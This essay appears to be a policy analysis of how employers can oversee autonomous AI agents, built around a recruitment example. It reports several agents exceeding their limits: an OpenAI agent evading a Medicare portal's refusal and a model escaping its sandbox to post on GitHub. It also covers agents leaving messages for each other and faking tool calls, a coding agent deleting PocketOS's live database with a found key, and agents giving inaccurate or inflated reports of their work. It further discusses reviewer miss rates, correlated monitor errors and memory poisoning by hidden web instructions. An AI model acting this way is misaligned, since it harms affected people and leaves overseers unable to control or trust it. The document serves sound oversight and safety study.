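In another case, nobody responded while the agent was running. OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. On 18 June an agent requested information from the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The portal blocked the request, but the agent got around the restriction and opened files that weren't public. The portal holds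 aggregate statistics, and officials don't believe the agent reached any personal medical information.

The government's own systems didn't detect the breach either. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent "didn't accept no for an answer". A refusal is one of the easiest signals to monitor because the server has already recorded it. A program could flag any agent that obtains something soon after a server refused to provide it, without having to understand the agent's goal.

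Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, when it reviewed old runs because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there read the email the next day, told the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

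That was 96 days after the breach. OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice it and nearly four more to report it, and the agency took another 12 days to follow up. Live monitoring would have shortened only the first delay. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation before informing the agencies, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company can usually stop its own agent before it knows everything that happened, and it can warn the people affected at that point too.

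### The model whose access OpenAI paused

The third case began badly but ended better than the others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The benchmark's general instructions told participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub.

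OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. This doesn't seem to have harmed anyone, but if the submission had revealed a trade secret, OpenAI couldn't have made it confidential again. During the hour before the submission, a monitor could have detected that the model was trying to leave its sandbox.

After incidents like this, OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better during long runs, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Because the agent is already paused, the user's decision, which is the slowest step, no longer delays stopping it.

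To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. One miss was a command to end every process the model had permission to end. The command did no damage because it timed out, so its low rating may partly reflect luck.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. It didn't give a false alarm rate, but said it was still tuning the system to interrupt people less. It published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Its improved monitoring of one model's internal use had not helped with tests that the monitors didn't cover.

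### When the agent asks for help

An agent can also escalate, which means handing a question or decision to a person. OpenAI's earlier models did this almost by accident, because they stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. The long-running model often kept trying. A company that upgrades its agent may therefore receive fewer escalations even if problems haven't become rarer.

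Agents are especially likely to need help with tasks that they can't complete. In the hacking test, no OpenAI model had ever answered 198 of the 898 tasks correctly. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise a broken or impossible task and ask for clarification or stop safely. An employer can include similar guidance in its instructions. The recruitment plan tells the agent to list any file that won't open and move on, so the agent has an acceptable way to give up.

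Agents may also ask for help with the wrong thing. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and didn't recognise when employees were exploiting its discounts. While these losses continued, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. It tried to contact Anthropic's security team only after somebody told it that it was a computer program, so it was escalating an imaginary emergency rather than the losses.

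Interruptions give some indication of how often agents fail to ask. In the usage data from the previous section, experienced users interrupted about 9% of Claude Code's turns, and 32% of all interruptions supplied missing context or corrections. If that share also holds for experienced users, they supplied these in about 3% of turns. The agent could have asked first in at least some of those turns. An agent that asks more often than people interrupt it isn't necessarily careful, because its questions may be about other things. To measure how often an agent fails to ask, a company would have to check how many interruptions an earlier question would have prevented.

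### Automated reviewers

A person can't read 150 actions an hour from each of several agents, so companies increasingly use an AI model to review them. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have run by default in "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer replaces most permission prompts. The reviewer checks each action before the agent takes it, so the only delay is the time the check takes.

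Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a procedure for checking an agent's actions and stopping it after repeated refusals. The agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check. An AI model quickly screens most other actions, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the same model examines the action again, reasoning in writing before it decides. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the system hands over to a person, or ends the run if there is no user interface.

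Anthropic measured both kinds of error on three sets of actions.

| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At these rates, adding the second check would reduce the number of ordinary actions wrongly stopped from 170 in 2,000 to eight, but it more than doubles the share of real overreach that gets through. The miss rate is based on only 52 cases of overreach, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. If such overreach is harder to detect, the reviewer probably misses more of it.

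The limit of 20 refusals should rarely interrupt harmless work, since a run of 2,000 ordinary actions would produce only about eight false alarms. But it can't stop a dangerous action that the reviewer approves on the first attempt.

In the experiment with a planted dangerous command, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 89% of the commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The second comparison is weaker because users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

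BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with a less favourable result. The researchers ran Claude Code in scenarios that varied how many objects an action affected and how risky the environment was. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the agent's permission and stopped 19.8% of the acceptable ones. Some of the misses occurred because auto mode doesn't check certain kinds of action, but it also missed 70.3% of the overreaching actions it did check.

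The two tests used different actions, so this figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, but an employer can't assume that either figure applies to its own agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Reviewers that share the agent's errors

Auto mode's reviewer is a Claude model, like the agent it checks. The two have probably learned from similar data, so they may misread an instruction in the same way. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes, and the reviewer might take this as permission to overwrite their history, as the agent presumably did.

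Anthropic tries to keep the reviewing model's judgement independent of the agent's by showing it only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, which could persuade it, or the web pages and files that may have misled the agent. This stops errors from passing from the agent to the reviewer, but it doesn't prevent errors that both models would make on their own.

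Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a second reviewer. If two reviewers each missed 17% of bad actions and made their mistakes independently, together they would miss only about 3%. But if all the models shared a misunderstanding that made them miss 10% of bad actions, and each reviewer independently missed about 8% of the rest, one reviewer would still miss 17% and two together would miss about 10.5%. Adding more similar reviewers would never bring the rate below 10%.

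Anthropic's experiment suggests that even people and models miss some of the same commands. The testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it let through (5%). Blocking every command that either the testers or auto mode objected to would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Perhaps some commands were less obviously dangerous to people and models alike. More careful testers might have caught more, but the overlap is a reason to measure a second reviewer on the cases that the first one misses.

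A check that works differently from the agent may help more than a second, similar model. If the recruitment agent overlooks a forklift licence in a long paragraph, a similar model may overlook it too, while an ordinary program that searches for the word "forklift" would find it. The program would miss a licence described in other words, which the model might catch.

OpenAI draws a similar lesson from the attack on Hugging Face, and now wants several overlapping controls that don't depend on one another. The 956 secrets that its agents read included credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. A monitor should therefore have its own accounts, which the agent can't access.

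### What a stop has to do

If the recruiter types "stop" into the chat, that is only another instruction, which the agent may not follow, so the harness has to enforce the stop by refusing any further tool calls. She should also be able to trigger the stop from her phone, because having to get to her office computer first would delay it.

To stop the sub-agents and any scheduled jobs along with the main agent, the harness needs a current list of everything the run has started, including anything a sub-agent started.

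Next, the employer has to revoke the run's passwords, keys and open sessions, along with any accounts that the agents created. During OpenAI's clean-up, for example, staff shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, all in the first hours of 20 July. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

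Keys that still work after a run ends are a particular danger because another agent can use them. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

The safe state that the EU AI Act requires is hard to reach in the middle of a transaction. Suppose the recruitment agent marks each rejected applicant "sending", sends the letter and then changes the mark to "rejected". After a stop, only the applicants still marked "sending" are in doubt. With ten sub-agents, that is at most ten people, and the recruiter can check in the mail system whether each got a letter. With payments, the employer should ask the bank what happened before anyone tries again, or it may pay twice.

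The harness could also let each sub-agent finish its current applicant before it halts. This takes a few seconds longer but leaves no applicant half-processed, so it is better if the letters only contain a wrong date. If the agent is sending applicants' data to a stranger, the employer should cut off its access immediately and fix the inconsistent records later. The recruiter therefore needs two buttons, or a clear rule about which kind of stop a single button triggers.

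Stopping an agent can also do harm, as with the bank's agent that blocks suspicious payments. The bank needs a replacement ready, such as a simpler program or a team of people, before it can confidently stop the agent.

An employer can test all this with invented applicants. It starts a run with ten sub-agents, presses the stop button at a random moment, and measures how long the last action takes to finish and how many applicants are left with an uncertain status. It can then use the measured time in the delay calculation instead of the one-minute guess.

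Someone also has to decide when the agent may start again. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and over the next day it fixed the weakness it had found. It resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July agents got back onto the internet through another weakness. The staff who handled the incident had dealt with the break-in but didn't understand why the agents were leaving messages for one another. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

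## Records, sampling and reversal after the run

Suppose the employer sets no approval point, the recruitment agent sends all 360 rejections overnight, and the recruiter reviews the run the next morning. She can still correct some errors, learn from them before the next batch and find out who was responsible. She can't prevent harm that an applicant has already suffered, and without good records she may not discover it.

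### What to record

To find out why the agent rejected the applicant with the overlooked forklift licence, the recruiter has to trace his letter back to her own request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a log should hold, including the task behind each action, the permission for it, the tool's inputs and outputs, the state of any delegation and the approval status. Here is what that log could look like for this applicant.

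| Record | Possible entry | What the recruiter can check |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Her instructions, and the text the model had at this step | Whether the agent still had the right criteria |
| Permissions | Read access to 400 CVs until 6 p.m. | Whether the agent stayed within its scope |
| Tool calls | Opened file 17, received page 1 of 2 | Whether the agent saw the whole CV |
| Data | The CV as it was that day; "licence: none found" | Whether the CV or the extraction was wrong |
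| Approvals | None needed, under a rule the personnel director signed | Who accepted the risk |
| Sub-agents | "Record certificates for files 1–40" | Whether the task changed when the main agent passed it on |

The log needs to include the text the model was given at each step, because the harness may shorten the history of a long run to make room for new text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a chain of failures in which this shortening removes a limit the user had set. If the log held only the original instructions, the agent would seem to have ignored a limit that was no longer in its input.

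Sub-agents make responsibility harder to trace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends logging who passed on each task, under what authority, when and with what result, and linking each entry to the task that led to it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) would also include the people who own a system and any exceptions they granted. Without this information, the log might show that the agent was allowed to send the letters but not who decided that nobody had to read them first.

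The agent must not be able to edit these records. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes a log that only a supervising program can write to, with no entries ever removed. The employer can also compare the log with records that the harness doesn't write, such as the mail server's list of sent letters.

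A complete log would contain a second copy of 400 people's CVs, which creates a privacy risk. The employer could instead log a digital fingerprint of each CV and store the file with tighter access controls. But once the employer deletes the file, nobody can use the fingerprint to check whether the CV mentioned a licence.

### Why the agent's summary isn't enough

The agent's own report, such as "I reviewed all 400 applications and sent the letters", is much easier to read than 2,000 log entries, but it may not be true.

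*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 AI models on review tasks with files small enough for each model to take in. It counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent's report claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to use sub-agents got more files read, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. These rates probably overstate how often this happens in ordinary work, because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour and the researchers made the tasks harder.

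Agents also write unreliable reports about real work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. The agents had often done genuine work but overstated what it achieved. One agent reported that its fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the previous version.

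*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used the same collection of coding sessions, so the study isn't fully independent. The agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is expected, since a summary leaves things out and the typical session had 59 actions. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. A recruiter who approved a plan could therefore read a reassuring summary of a run that didn't follow it.

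Software can compare agents' reports with logs. A detector that Yang and colleagues built found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. But such checkers need testing. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had an AI model judge whether the logs supported each of 99 claims, it accepted 67% of them, while a human coder accepted 36%.

### How many cases to check

Reading all 360 rejected applicants' CVs would take the recruiter 60 hours, so she reads a random sample. If a share q of the rejections is wrong, each one she picks is right with a probability of 1 − q. The chance that all n in her sample are right is about (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one is wrong is about

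1 − (1 − q)^n

A sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrongful rejection if 5% of the rejections are wrong, but only a 45% chance if 1% are. Finding no wrongful rejections in 60 CVs is therefore weak reassurance, because 18 people could plausibly still have been wrongly rejected.

The formula also assumes that she recognises every error she looks at. If she catches only 60% of them, q becomes 0.6q, and her chance of finding at least one falls to 84% in the first case and 30% in the second.

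A larger sample helps, but rare errors make it expensive. If four of the 360 rejections are wrong, she has to read 189 CVs for a 95% chance of including at least one of the four. That is more than 31 hours of work. (The formula alone would give a higher number, because it ignores that she never draws the same person twice.)

She can reach the same 95% chance of finding at least one error by reading 60 CVs from each of five batches, if the agent keeps making errors in 1% of cases and she recognises them. By the fifth batch, she will probably know that the agent has a problem and can fix it for future applicants. But people in the first batch may have had their rejections for months, and it may be too late to correct them.

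### Looking where errors are likely

Suppose the log shows that the agent had trouble with 60 of the 360 files, perhaps because it received only part of the CV, and that three of the four wrongful rejections are among these 60. A random sample of 60 files from the whole batch would contain 0.67 wrongful rejections on average. If the recruiter instead reads 40 of the 60 problem files and 20 of the other 300, she can expect to find about two, with a 97% chance of finding at least one.

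The 20 other files are included because nobody can list every kind of error in advance. The recruiter can't treat the result as the agent's overall error rate, because she deliberately looked where errors were common. Scaling up from two errors in 60 files would give 12 wrongful rejections among 360 people, three times the true number.

Irreversible actions are also too rare to leave to random sampling. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 0.3% of tool calls matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. At that rate, a random sample of 60 tool calls has only about an 18% chance of containing one. Since the log records the type of each command, a program can pick out all the irreversible ones.

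### Finding one error doesn't repair the rest

If 18 rejections are wrong, a random sample of 60 will contain three of them on average. The recruiter can write to those three people, but the other 15 remain wrongly rejected.

To help them, she has to find out whether the errors share a cause. If the log shows that the agent read only the first page of each CV, she can list everyone with a longer CV and have a corrected agent extract their qualifications again. If the 18 errors have nothing in common, she has to read the remaining 300 CVs or accept that some people outside the sample won't get a correction.

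### The PocketOS deletion

The employer has to be able to reverse any error the recruiter finds. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, nearly learned too late that it couldn't reverse an error. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months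 old.

If a person had deleted the volume from Railway's dashboard, PocketOS would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's API carried out the same deletion immediately, according to the company's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

More than 30 hours later, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the data. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and both companies say they got the data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

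PocketOS could not have counted on this. Crane's post got millions of views. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Backups don't always restore everything either. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that only part of the data was recovered after Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test environment in July.

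Crane also asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane called this a confession, but the model wrote it after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The command itself, which Railway confirmed, is much better evidence.

### Making actions reversible

Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours, however they are requested, and delays deleting the backups too. A delay only works if somebody notices the mistake in time. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, so an employer that holds rejection letters in this way should measure the delay in working days.

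Drafts avoid this deadline because they take effect only when a person releases them. The agent could enter "proposed: reject" in the database and leave the applicant's actual status unchanged.

If the agent has already changed the real status, a version history lets the employer restore the old entry for each affected applicant. This is usually better than returning the whole database to Friday's state, which would also erase everything the staff entered on Monday. If the employer does need the whole database restored, Railway can create a new copy from a chosen moment beside the existing one, so staff can compare the two. Restoring one of Railway's ordinary volume backups is riskier because it removes any newer backups.

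Separate backups protect against the loss of the database. Railway warns in its documentation that volume backups guard against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume. The employer should therefore keep a copy under an account that none of the agent's keys can access, and test restoring it before an emergency.

The employer may also have to reset the agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a chain of failures in which text from a web page with hidden instructions enters the agent's memory and leads to a forbidden action in a later session. In that example, rolling back the agent's files leaves other data from the session on the server that runs the model. An employer that corrects its database but not the agent's memory could get the same wrongful rejections in the next batch.

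### Undoing the effects

Restoring PocketOS's database didn't undo what had happened in the meantime. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The recruiter can change an applicant's status from "rejected" to "invited" in a second. If she does so the next morning and writes to him, the mistake may have done him little harm. If she does it six weeks later, he may have taken a worse job, or the employer may have filled the vacancy. Correcting his record then doesn't restore his chance at the job. The employer can offer him compensation or an interview for the next vacancy, but neither reverses the rejection.

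Applicants can help find errors sooner. An applicant with a forklift licence can spot a false "no licence found" in seconds, while the recruiter needs two minutes to look for the licence in his CV. The rejection letter has to give him the reason and a way to object, and a person has to open his CV if he objects. Article 22 of the GDPR also gives him a right to contest some automated rejections. Zhu and Cai treat complaints from affected people as evidence for checking and repairing an agent's work, which is a good reason to log the complaints with the run.

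Complaints won't reveal every error, though. If a third of the 18 wrongly rejected people object, 12 don't, perhaps because they assume the employer was right. Applicants also can't see that somebody else's inflated score pushed them out of the top 40. The recruiter should therefore treat each justified complaint as a reason to search for the same fault in other cases. She can also keep a few interview slots free until the deadline for objections passes, so that a successful objection can still lead to an interview.

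## Whether reduced human involvement can satisfy an oversight duty

An employer that stops approving each rejection letter may still limit the agent, monitor it and handle complaints well. Whether that satisfies its oversight duties depends partly on what each duty is for and on whether the employer can show that these measures do what the approvals were supposed to do.

### Preventing harm and guaranteeing a human decision

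Article 14 of the EU AI Act is meant to prevent or minimise risks, so a person's approval is useful only to the extent that it reduces them. Suppose the recruitment agent would wrongly reject 18 of 360 applicants. At one employer, a recruiter approves every letter but catches only 14% of the errors, the lowest rate in the experiments on reviewers, so she stops two or three wrongful rejections. At another employer, a program searches every CV for the qualification the agent couldn't find, and the recruiter reads only the CVs it flags. If she finds nine of the 18 errors, she prevents at least three times as many wrongful rejections with far fewer approvals. An authority that accepted only the first employer's arrangement would be judging oversight by the number of approvals rather than the harm prevented.

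This argument is much weaker under Article 22 of the GDPR, which protects people from solely automated decisions even if the decisions are accurate. An applicant may want to explain a gap in his CV to somebody who can take it into account, and the employer can't meet that request by showing that its agent makes fewer mistakes than a recruiter.

Even under Article 14, the employer needs evidence of how many wrongful rejections the old arrangement prevented and how many the new one prevents. Few employers deliberately insert errors to test this. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether an employer that promises to prevent the same harm by other means can do so or just wants to save on staff.

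### Fewer approvals and a good record

Asking for fewer approvals could also make each approval better. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant requests lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. They would ask for people's attention mainly before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects someone other than the user. An airline's agent, for example, would ask just before it buys or cancels a ticket. It would show the exact itinerary, the final price, the travellers affected and any restrictions, because "shall I proceed?" gives the customer too little information.

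This is a good reason to move approvals to where they matter, but it doesn't prove that people will judge the remaining cases better. In Yan's experiment, people who got 10 prompts caught no more overreach than those who got 18. An employer that cuts its approvals from 400 to 80 should therefore measure how many errors reviewers catch in those 80 cases. It also needs some other protection for the 320 people whose cases nobody reads.

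An agent might also earn its autonomy by working well, as a new employee does, but an error-free record proves less than it seems to. As with random samples, an agent with an error rate of 3/n has about a 5% chance of getting n cases in a row right, if its errors are independent. After 400 correct decisions, an error rate of 0.75% is therefore still plausible, which would mean three wrong decisions in the next 400. After 10,000 correct payments, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. An agent that makes 50,000 payments a year would then get 15 of them wrong, which would cost €150,000 if each error cost €10,000.

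A record may also fail to carry over to a new setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe what happened when Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive. The business did much better in Anthropic's own offices but much worse at the Wall Street Journal, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The employees there were new customers, and some of them presumably tried harder to trick it.

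A careful employee usually stays careful from one month to the next, but an agent may be switched to a different model in that time. After a change of model or settings, the employer should bring back some of the approvals until it has new evidence that the agent is reliable.

### How EU law treats trading algorithms

Financial law has long allowed machines to take consequential actions without a person approving each one. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order "with limited or no human intervention". Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, sets out what firms must do instead of approving orders.

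Before an algorithm trades, the firm must test it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its use. The firm then introduces it within preset limits, such as caps on the number of securities and the value of orders.

Software checks every order before it leaves the firm. It must block or cancel orders outside a set price range and stop orders above a maximum value or volume. The firm must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. Once the algorithm reaches that limit, the system switches it off until a designated employee turns it back on.

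While the algorithm runs, the trader in charge of it and an independent risk function both monitor it in real time. Alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. The firm also needs a kill function to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Afterwards, the firm checks its trades and its overall exposure, and once a year it reviews and validates its algorithms.

This is good evidence that legislators accept forms of control other than approving every action. But the rules still require a person to authorise the algorithm, two separate functions to monitor it and somebody to decide whether it may restart. Trading is therefore only a partial precedent for an employer that wants to leave an agent running unwatched overnight.

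### What happened at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the causes in a 2013 order against the firm. A technician failed to install new software on one of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. That server still held code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. When trading began, a signal meant for the new software activated the old code, which no longer counted completed orders and so kept sending more. Knight made over 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

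Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that referred to the error, but nobody had designed them as alerts, and staff didn't generally read such messages when they arrived. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Knight's main tool for monitoring risk relied on people to watch it.

Automatic limits and alerts are meant to prevent these failures. Knight's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion in total, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. An enforced limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders almost immediately.

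An alert would have helped much less. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so the firm would have lost less than $1 million by the time an alert came after five seconds. If staff had then needed five minutes to understand the problem and stop the system, the firm would have lost about another $50 million. A kill function wouldn't have recovered that money, because it cancels only unfilled orders.

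Human intervention at first made things worse. Staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too. They had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, because they could change the system, but not epistemic access, because they didn't know what the change would do.

Having rules in force doesn't ensure that a firm's controls work, either. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked part of it, but the approval screen was again weaker than a software limit because the trader could dismiss the pop-up warning without reading all the alerts in it. The firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 and criticised the lack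 of a hard block on the whole order.

### Why agents are harder to limit than trading algorithms

A trading order has only a few fields, such as the security, price, quantity and venue, so a firm can set a limit for each. A bank can similarly restrict its payment agent to known accounts, with limits of €5,000 per payment and €50,000 per day. But a general office agent may write any email or run any command, and nobody can list all the harmful ones in advance.

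The recruitment agent is somewhere in between. The employer can restrict it to sending each applicant one of two fixed letters, but can't check the entry "licence: none found" with a limit like a price range, because the entry looks normal whether it is right or wrong. The closest equivalent would be a limit on the whole batch, such as pausing the agent if it finds no licence in more than 20% of the CVs. This could catch a fault that affects all applicants, but not a single overlooked licence.

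Trading firms also test an algorithm on the assumption that its behaviour will not change much afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar assumption in the AI Act, which treats a system as having clear boundaries at deployment and a fairly stable risk profile. They argue that this assumption becomes unreliable for agents, which act and adapt on their own, and that the Act's approach to oversight appears ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. Trading-style rules for agents would therefore need to require repeated testing, perhaps after every change to an agent's model, tools or memory.

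How far a regulator can trust a firm to set its own limits also depends on who bears the loss from an error. Knight's error cost the firm so much that it needed rescue financing within days, which gives other trading firms a reason to install limits. The employer loses little from wrongly rejecting an applicant and may never learn of the mistake. A regulator has less reason to trust the limits an employer chooses, since they mostly protect applicants.

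### Whether people should give up control at all

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues, all then at Hugging Face, reject full autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank agents by how much control the user gives up. The lowest level is a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next, and the highest is an agent that writes and runs its own code without limits set in advance. They argue that the risks to people grow with each level, because errors, privacy breaches and security failures become harder to contain when nobody has to approve the next action.

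One example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People averted disaster by comparing different warning systems, which they would have had no chance to do if a machine had been able to launch a response by itself.

The conclusion applies to fewer agents than the title may suggest. Even if nobody approves its actions, a recruitment agent limited to two fixed letters, with no web access and a spending cap, is far from being able to write and run any code. Zhu and Cai's separate dimensions help here because an agent with narrow authority can do only limited harm, even when it runs alone for hours. Coding agents are closer to the kind Mitchell is concerned about. The one at PocketOS found a key that nobody had meant to give it and used the key to delete a database.

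The 1980 case also depended on people having a second source of information and enough time to consult it. A recruiter who sees only the agent's summary has neither, so the example supports giving her the CV at least as strongly as it supports asking for her signature.

### Oversight that makes a bad system acceptable

The technology policy scholar Ben Green makes a different objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, published in 2022. He examined 41 policies and found that they expect people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, override it for good reasons and avoid being swayed by it. According to the research he reviews, people can't do these things reliably. He argues that the policies also do harm, because agencies can point to the human overseer to justify using a flawed or controversial system, and vendors and agencies can shift responsibility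 to frontline staff.

Green gives good reasons to doubt that human approval is effective. He wants an agency first to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Supporters of autonomous agents may cite his doubts about approval, but he doesn't conclude that an agency should remove the ineffective reviewer and keep the system.

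Applied to recruitment, this would require the employer to test its reviewers before the agent rejected anyone, reversing the usual order. The employer would have to run the agent alongside ordinary recruitment, plant errors and publish the share that the reviewers caught. If they caught 14%, the employer would have to improve the arrangement or give up the plan, whether or not it called the recruiter a human in the loop.

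Green wrote about governments, which owe the public a justification that a private employer may not owe. An employer could instead submit its evidence to a works council or an independent auditor, though neither represents the applicants very well. Requiring evidence first also delays systems that might be better than the recruiters they replace. A trial in which recruiters still make every decision reduces this problem, because the employer can collect data without exposing applicants to the agent's mistakes.

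### The person who takes the blame

Poor oversight can also harm the overseer. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system may take the blame for what happened, despite having little control over it, and so protect the system and the company behind it.

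One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left pilots with little practice at this kind of flying and handed over control at a very difficult moment. Public accounts that concentrated on the pilots' errors paid less attention to how the system had helped produce them.

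A recruiter could end up in this position under any of the arrangements. If she signs 280 rejections, the employer can say she approved them. If she watches a dashboard while 360 letters go out in 12 minutes, the employer can say she failed to press "stop". Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer to assign a competent overseer with authority and support, but that may not protect her from being dismissed.

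Removing the recruiter from the process would spare her the blame, but then perhaps nobody would accept it. It is better to hold the person who chose the arrangement responsible. The personnel director who allowed the agent to reject people without anyone reading their CVs should sign that decision and the evidence for it. The log should also show what the recruiter saw and how long she had, because this is her best defence if the employer later blames her for missing an error.

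### Records without remedies

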